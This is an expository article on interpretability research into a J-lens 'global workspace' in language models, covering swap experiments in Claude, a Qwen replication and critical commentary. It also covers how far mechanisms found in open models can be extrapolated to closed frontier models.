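The team ran most of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main intervention swaps two concepts. If V holds the J-lens vectors of the two concepts and V† is its pseudoinverse, the model's coordinates along them are c = V†h, and the swap is

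h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. The rest of the activity stays the same.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and the team swaps it for another before the model names it | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| Control | The model copies a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits | "Orange" topped the J-lens list although the model never wrote it |
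| Reasoning | The team swaps an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about legs | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
| Flexible use | The team makes the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | The team swaps Spanish for French while the model works on a Spanish passage | The model named French and a French author, but still continued the passage in Spanish |

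In the reasoning experiment, the model evidently used the animal to work out the number. Swapping the unspoken step, "spider", for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than directly swapping the answer, "8", for "6". If the vector for "spider" had already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. They built concept directions without using the J-lens, split each into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

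| What the team swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports | Answer to a two-step question changed |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For report, the part of the concept direction inside the J-space typically held only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance. This table is the best evidence for the claim, because a tool that found only one of many equivalent ways to influence the model would not produce such a large difference.

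In another test, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model classified sentiment and answered ordinary multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text instead of the J-space.

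The team also revisited concept injection, adding one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the question. The model named the concept in 54% of trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content cut this rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. The team measured the model's answer at the point where it names the thought, so the test shows whether the model can name an injected concept, not whether it notices one.

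This result differs from what Lederman and Mahowald saw in Qwen, where naming the concept depended heavily on injection during the reply. This may be because they used ordinary concept directions. If most of such a direction lies outside the J-space in Qwen, as it does in Claude, most of what they injected would have done little to help the model name the concept.

### Nanda's replication in Qwen 3.6 27B

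Anthropic sent a draft to several outside experts and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages of 128 tokens each.

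| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| A distinct band of workspace layers | Similar, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands |
| Questions across languages, and text with typos | Reproduced |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda nevertheless counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
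| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the unspoken step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme, and multi-step arithmetic | Did not reproduce |

The two-step result is the most important difference. In Claude, the unspoken step had its effect before the answer did, which ruled out the simpler explanation that swapping the step also partly swaps the answer. That explanation is still possible in Qwen, where "France" and "Paris" may be related closely enough in the model's activity for this to happen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two.

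He also suggests that errors in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the failures with rhymes and arithmetic. The rhyme result, at least, is consistent with the finding that Qwen3-32B does not use the line break to plan a rhyme, although that finding came from a different test on an earlier model.

The central claim is that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. Nanda considers this established. He is less sure that the detailed properties hold in other models, and he gives no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

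One new finding in the replication involved Chinese phrases that are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens list when a sentence was ambiguous. Qwen normally recognized the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team steered against these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, however, and Nanda presents the result as preliminary. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies do something similar, but that the J-lens cannot show it because no single English token has that meaning.

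### How much the workspace holds

In the same collection, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global neuronal workspace theory, welcome the findings but question the capacity figure. Human working memory holds about three or four items, and a workspace with 25 would be less of a bottleneck. They suggest that counting tokens inflates the figure, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. For example, "whale", "fish" and "ocean" may belong to a single thought about a shark.

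After the two neuroscientists had written their first draft, Anthropic's team had the model read lists of 80 words and counted how many of them ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present across all the workspace layers combined, but only one or two in any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not yet reached. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few tokens. The J-space seems to hold a few ideas, each spread over many tokens.

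Dehaene and Naccache now describe the system as limited in capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble human ones, partly because doing two things at once impairs the model less than they would expect. Its performance fell only moderately when it had to maintain a concept while solving an arithmetic problem.

The team also looked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace, by feeding Claude inputs that blended two country names. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through the model switched sharply to one country or the other. In an accompanying commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the theory describes a workspace that broadcasts to separate specialist modules, which no one has shown language models to have.

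### Size, post-training and tools

Model size is a poor predictor of how well a model reports injected concepts. Gemma 3 27B named them more often than Llama 3.1 405B did, and a model with 7 billion parameters could do the task after training. There is less evidence on how size affects the workspace. Swapping an unspoken step changed the answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the larger Claude models were better at holding a concept in mind when instructed to. Anthropic's team says it does not know how the workspace changes with size, or whether small models have one. Nanda's team built a J-lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. It seemed to work, but they did not check it closely.

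Post-training matters more for detecting injected concepts than for having a J-space. The base models Lindsey tested showed no net ability to detect them, and Macar and colleagues found that open models detected them best when answering as an assistant. The J-space is already present in the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though post-training changes what it contains. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the J-lens list for the post-trained model included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had finished the message. The base model's list showed words such as "pain" and "feels", the same as for a safe dose. An open base model may therefore be useful for finding a workspace but a poor guide to what an assistant's workspace contains or what the assistant will say about itself.

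Results also depend on the tool. The standard J-lens covers only concepts that have a token of their own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer phrases. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the lens mathematically and finds that much of its output concerns tokens the model will write soon. A modified version was better at finding the correct intermediate concepts. A concept missing from a J-lens list may therefore still be present in the model.

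Differences in fitting the lens are less likely to explain Nanda's failures. He used 25 passages and Anthropic used 1,000, but Anthropic found that ten work almost as well. Researchers also tend to carry over the depth at which they read the lens from work on Claude. *U-Space* (2026) cites the Anthropic results and fixes this depth in advance at two-thirds of the way through each model, although it also compares results across layers. Nanda's less distinct bands suggest that the depth needs checking in each new model.

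Architecture could also matter. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers several times. Because the J-lens is derived from the model's own computation rather than from a separately trained reader, the paper treats a failure of the lens to carry over as possible evidence about the architecture.

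## From a small open model to a claim about a closed one

Every mechanism described so far belongs to particular models, but people who cite such findings often want a conclusion about ChatGPT or another model whose internals no outsider can examine. Written out, their inference looks like this:

1. An open model S does X by mechanism M.
2. A closed model T also does X.
3. Models that do X do it by M.
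4. So T does X by M.

Experiments on S can support the first statement, and tests of T's outputs can support the second. Neither supports the third, which the conclusion requires.

### What each claim needs

Other claims based on the same finding need different premises.

| Claim | Premise needed besides the finding in S | A result that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Some language model can do X by M | None, if S is a language model | Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks beliefs in simple stories by looking up labels |
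| Large models do X by M | Large models that do X share S's method | Gemma-3-27B uses the line break when it rhymes, but Llama-3.1-70B does not |
| Large models cannot do X | Whatever stops S also stops larger models | Only the largest Chinchilla could answer multiple-choice questions by letter |
| Large models do not rely on a shortcut | Large models have no more use for the shortcut than S had | One-layer networks outgrew memorized sums, but larger open models add partly with many narrow rules |

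One model is enough to show that something is possible. If someone argues that no language model could keep track of a character's beliefs because it only predicts words, a single model that does so refutes the argument. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues accept even a closed model for this purpose, since its outputs can show that it has the ability. For claims about mechanisms, they do not accept closed models; open weights are sometimes enough, but some questions also require the training data or code. The small model must also be a language model if it is to show what language models can do. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, shows what a transformer can learn, but it is not a language model.

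All four claims assume that researchers have identified M correctly in S. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that papers often run together: whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, what role a component plays, how the roles fit together, and what stays the same across models. It gives the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once when one brain region is briefly silenced but lose their song only temporarily when the region is permanently destroyed, so the immediate effect overstates what the region contributes. Ablation in language models has a related problem, because later components partly make up for a missing head. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different things in different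 papers, so two teams may report the same M after measuring different things.

A claim that large models use a mechanism is safer when the mechanism is described abstractly. Hu and colleagues note that circuit-level algorithms have stayed fairly stable across training and scale while the components that carry them out changed. The algorithm "find the repeated name and give the other one" held from GPT-2 small to Pythia, but the list of heads did not. An abstract claim is also safer because the researcher is asserting less.

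Negative claims are the riskiest to generalize to larger models. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that a behavior that emerges at some size cannot, by definition, be studied in proxy models below that size, which developers train by a large model's recipe with far less computation. A negative finding does generalize when the larger model shares its cause. For example, an ordinary one-layer transformer of any width cannot form an induction head, because the head depends on an earlier layer.

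Philosophers also make negative claims about language models in general. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if these models think at all, they only associate one thought with another and never infer one from another. They base this on behavior, saying that how a model moves between thoughts can be changed only in ways that would change an association. Their argument avoids extrapolating from a small model's internals, but it still depends on the premise that this holds for every model of the current type, including closed ones.

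Othello-GPT is also the standard example of ruling out a shortcut. Every game starts with one of four moves, and the researchers left all games with one of those openings out of the training data. The model did just as well on the games it had not seen. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that a lookup table is an implausible explanation, since the model had no stored answers for those games. But this excludes only one shortcut. Later researchers suggested that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by applying thousands of narrow rules to its representation of the board. The test also depends on knowing what the training data left out. Outsiders can write new problems for a closed model, but they cannot be sure that its training data contained nothing similar.

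### "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?"

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, published in a philosophy journal in 2026, shows how these claims can blend together. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into two questions, whether the models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. For the first, they take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation, including that an internal state must carry information about the world and that it must cause the system's behavior. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations and leave the question of dispositions open.

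Their evidence comes from several kinds of model:

- In Othello-GPT, probes read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and changing that activity changed the model's moves.
- A one-layer network learned to add on a clock by rotation.
- Llama-2, an open-weight model, represents places and dates along directions that match real geography and chronology.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes and uses the same features for a concept in several languages.
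- GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave sensible answers in tests of concepts such as colors, directions and tools.

Only the last item concerns OpenAI's models, and it consists entirely of outputs. The analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku is new in the published version. Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint took its evidence about internals from open and specially trained models, and noted in a footnote that the exact architectural changes in more advanced models were not public.

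They say they "move freely back and forth" between language models and the chatbots built on them because a chatbot works by sampling from a language model. The models on their list resemble ChatGPT mainly in their basic architecture. This similarity is some support, but networks with the same architecture can learn different methods for the same task, as the clock and pizza networks did.

They also shift between two claims. Their examples are enough to show that language models *can* meet the conditions for representation, but the claim that language models *do* have robust representations depends on ChatGPT resembling those examples. This second claim is still more plausible than a claim about a particular circuit, because ChatGPT could meet the conditions with internal states quite unlike Othello-GPT's.

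Critics had objected to arguments from Othello before the preprint appeared. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) called Othello a toy problem. It argued that the real world has many more parts and that text only partly describes the relations between them, so ChatGPT's representations of the world seemed to be made of fragments that did not quite fit together. It based this on ChatGPT's erratic performance in 2023, which is weak evidence about current models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of model on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found stronger evidence of an internal board than the original study had. This answers the worry that the result was peculiar to one small model, but not the complaint about toy problems, because all seven learned the same game.

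Goldstein and Levinstein accept part of that complaint. They doubt that modeling Othello is enough to show that a model understands physical causes, and they list failures, including GPT-4o's failure on simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. They suggest that the representations exist in such cases but are very complex and depend heavily on context. They say they aim to clarify the debate, not settle it.

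Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reject the method of finding an internal state, comparing it with a list of what beliefs do, and calling it a belief if it matches. They use Goldstein and Levinstein as an example. Such a list cannot separate belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Because acceptance changes with what is at stake while belief follows the evidence, an observer has to vary the situation and see how behavior changes. Using a probe to decode "true" from a model's activity does not do this. Friedman and Duede would start from behavior in many contexts and use internal analysis to explain it.

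They also report a more radical objection by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that mechanistic findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what a brain does but isn't part of its neural circuitry, so someone who recorded only the neurons would never find it.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect progress partly because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Friedman and Duede doubt that even perfect access would settle whether a model has desires. For ChatGPT, only OpenAI has that access. If OpenAI published the parameters, Friedman and Duede's objection would still stand, but researchers could look for the representations in ChatGPT directly instead of inferring them from a small open model.

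### Extrapolation in biology

Biologists have long faced a similar problem when they experiment on animals to learn about people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes how they can justify drawing conclusions about people from animals. They first work out the mechanism in the animal, then identify the stages at which animals and people are likely to differ, and compare the two at those stages. If any earlier difference would also produce a difference at a later stage, they only need to compare the later stage.

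One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a mold toxin that causes liver cancer readily in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns the toxin into a compound that binds to DNA, and mice neutralize this compound much more efficiently than rats. Researchers can study how human liver tissue neutralizes it and judge which animal is the better guide to humans without exposing anyone to the toxin.

Steel also warns that extrapolation can be circular. To know that rats resemble people in the relevant ways, a researcher must already know something about people, and a researcher who knew enough would not need the rats. Steel answers that partial knowledge can be enough if it covers the few stages where a difference is likely. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

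The case studies give a rough list of things to check: how the model splits text into tokens, whether its attention heads share keys and values, what post-training it had, and how deep in the network a signal appears. With another open model, a researcher can check all of these and then decide how far to trust that a circuit found elsewhere carries over. With a closed model, outsiders may not know even the architecture, and the output is the only stage they can always observe.

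Comparing outputs is not enough to show that two systems share a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce similar outputs, including in nervous systems. Prinz and colleagues (2004), whom Trott cites on the variety of biological circuits, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives a rhythmic movement in the stomachs of crustaceans. Versions with very different cell properties and connection strengths produced almost indistinguishable activity. The simulations show what is possible, but not how much real animals vary. The clock and pizza networks are an example of different mechanisms producing similar outputs in artificial networks.

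### Six models out of six

Researchers often present a finding in several models as evidence that it is general, and a simple formula shows what this is worth. Suppose that nothing is known in advance about how common a mechanism is, and that s out of n sampled models have it. The rule of succession, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the probability that the next model has it as

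(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Schiffman found a single axis for singular and plural in all six open models tested, so the rule gives a probability of 7/8 that a seventh model has one too. This assumes that the seventh comes from the same population as the first six and that the six are independent draws from it. But three of the six were sizes of GPT-2. If each of the four model families counts only once, the estimate falls to 5/6.

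The number-comparison study shows how badly the rule can do across model families. In all four Qwen models, the signal for the answer appeared at about the same relative depth. From those four results, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next model will match, and a 5/6 × 6/7, or about 71%, chance that the next two both will. Neither of the next two, Llama and Gemma, fit the pattern.

A frontier model differs more from the open models that researchers study than Llama does from Qwen. It is usually larger, and its data, post-training and perhaps its architecture are different and unpublished. Researchers also did not choose the open models at random. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

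Let p be the probability that the frontier model belongs to the same population as the sample, and q the probability that it has the mechanism if it does not. Then

P(frontier model has the mechanism) = p × 7/8 + (1 − p) × q

If p is one half, the result is anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94, depending on q, which the six open models don't help estimate. Finding the mechanism in 98 out of 98 open models would raise 7/8 to 99/100, but the result would still range from 0.495 to 0.995. More models of the same kind make the estimate for that kind more precise, but only evidence about how the frontier model is related to them narrows the range.

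### Testing a series of sizes

A trend across model sizes can provide such evidence. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such predictions work best for loss, which changes smoothly with size, and often fail when the training recipe also changes. Small models alone cannot show whether a trend continues, so someone has to check it at a larger size.

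König and colleagues write about the effects of training choices, but the same reasoning applies to circuits. Some internal properties change gradually. Induction heads are present at every size tested, but they matter less for few-shot learning as models grow. Other properties appear suddenly or reverse. No smaller Gemma 3 model used the line break to plan a rhyme, and the number of pairs that Qwen2.5 models could bind rose with size up to 3 billion parameters but fell at 7 billion. In both cases, a series of models ending at 3 billion parameters would have misled researchers.

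The models in a series need to differ in little besides size. Models from different years also differ in data and design, and König and colleagues describe how this confounds comparisons. Newer models need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, which may reflect better architectures, but developers have also made their training data more like the benchmarks. Comparing GPT-2 with a 2025 Qwen model mixes the effects of all these changes with the effect of size. Testing a series in each of several model families, as the rhyme studies did, at least shows whether a trend is related to size or is specific to one developer's models.

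### Large open-weight models

The largest open models come close to the closed frontier in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models also trailed. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. These figures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

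Open models trail closed ones by three months, so researchers have much less excuse for reasoning from GPT-2 to the frontier. When a capability appears in a closed model, an open model with a similar score may well have it a few months later, and researchers can then examine how that model does it. They rarely do so at present. Only a few of the studies described here use models with more than 70 billion parameters, among them the introspection experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B.

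But the index measures ability, and the rhyme experiments showed that models with the same ability can use different methods. Several large open models from different companies are a better test than the best one alone. If they all use the same mechanism, a closed model trained in a similar way probably does too, though the calculation above still applies. If their mechanisms differ, a claim about the closed model has no basis until someone examines its internals.

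### Checking a mechanism through a closed model's answers

Some mechanisms can be tested from a model's outputs alone, because they lead to characteristic mistakes. Anthropic's account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests such a test. One path estimates the size of the answer and another finds the last digit, so a poor estimate should make the answer exactly ten too high or too low. By contrast, forgetting to carry in the schoolbook method makes the answer ten too low, and this can happen only when there is something to carry.

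| Sum | Right answer | Mistake from a forgotten carry | Mistakes from a poor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 or 105 |
| 32 + 45 | 77 | None | 67 or 87 |

An answer of 85 to the first sum would fit both methods. Frequent answers such as 105 to the first sum or 87 to the second would count against the schoolbook method. The test would need much longer numbers, because current models rarely get two-digit sums wrong.

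Binding offers another test. In long lists, the open models represented an item's position only approximately, so their wrong answers in the middle of a list should tend to come from nearby items. A researcher could count how often a closed model confuses nearby items and how often it confuses distant ones, without seeing its internal activations.

Published tests on closed models mostly start from theories about people. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one by Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick, who used a psychological theory of how people decide whether a word such as "mop" applies to an object. According to the theory, an object's physical structure and how someone uses it matter more than why it was made. Psychologists had tested the theory by giving people short stories that varied these factors. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 similar stories, and its judgments followed much the same pattern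 as people's. They did not conclude that GPT-4 builds a causal model of objects, since their evidence was only its answers.

In another study that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, Roma Patel and Pavlick taught GPT-3 to name directions on small grids from a few examples. GPT-3 still succeeded after they rotated the grids so that the answers no longer matched the ordinary meanings of left and right. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was repeating memorized pairs. A test on outputs can therefore weaken the case for a shortcut, but it does not identify the method the model used.

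Predicting behavior from a mechanism is hard even when a model's internals are open. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested whether internal analysis could predict how models would treat unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained hundreds of small models on two tasks, matching parentheses and forming questions, for which they knew the possible rules in advance. They describe the work as a proof of concept and expect the approach to be harder to apply to large models, where single attention heads matter less and structure is harder to identify.

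Michaelov and colleagues describe three further problems with closed models. Companies do not always announce changes to their models. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of prime numbers changed by as much as 60% from March to June 2023, and researchers can no longer use either of the GPT-3.5 versions tested. Users also interact with a whole system, which may include hidden instructions or reasoning, filters, web search or a calculator. Finally, most closed systems return only text, without the probabilities that would show when a model nearly gave the right answer.

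Hidden tools make such a test better at supporting the mechanism than at ruling it out. The predicted mistakes would be some evidence for the mechanism, because a calculator is unlikely to have produced them. If they do not appear, the model may lack the mechanism, or a tool may have prevented the mistakes.

### Companies' analyses of their own models

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by examining its own model, as Google DeepMind did with Chinchilla and Anthropic with several Claude models. These analyses are the only direct evidence about mechanisms in closed models. They are strong evidence about what is possible. For example, at least one commercial model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance.

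Outsiders cannot repeat a company's experiments on its closed models, and the company decides which results to publish. Nanda partially replicated the global workspace results in an open Qwen model. This is good evidence about how general the findings are, but he could not check the original measurements in Claude. Michaelov and colleagues also point out that once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody can replicate research on that model.

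An analysis of one company's model also does not establish anything about another's. Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence about a commercial model concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a conclusion about ChatGPT requires generalizing from Anthropic's training methods to OpenAI's. This is a smaller step than generalizing from Othello-GPT, because both companies train large assistants on broad collections of text. But Gemma and Llama also fit that description, and they plan rhymes differently.

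Automated tools might eventually make such steps unnecessary by mapping the circuits of every new model. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of so many maps. Also, only the owner of a closed model could run the tools on it.
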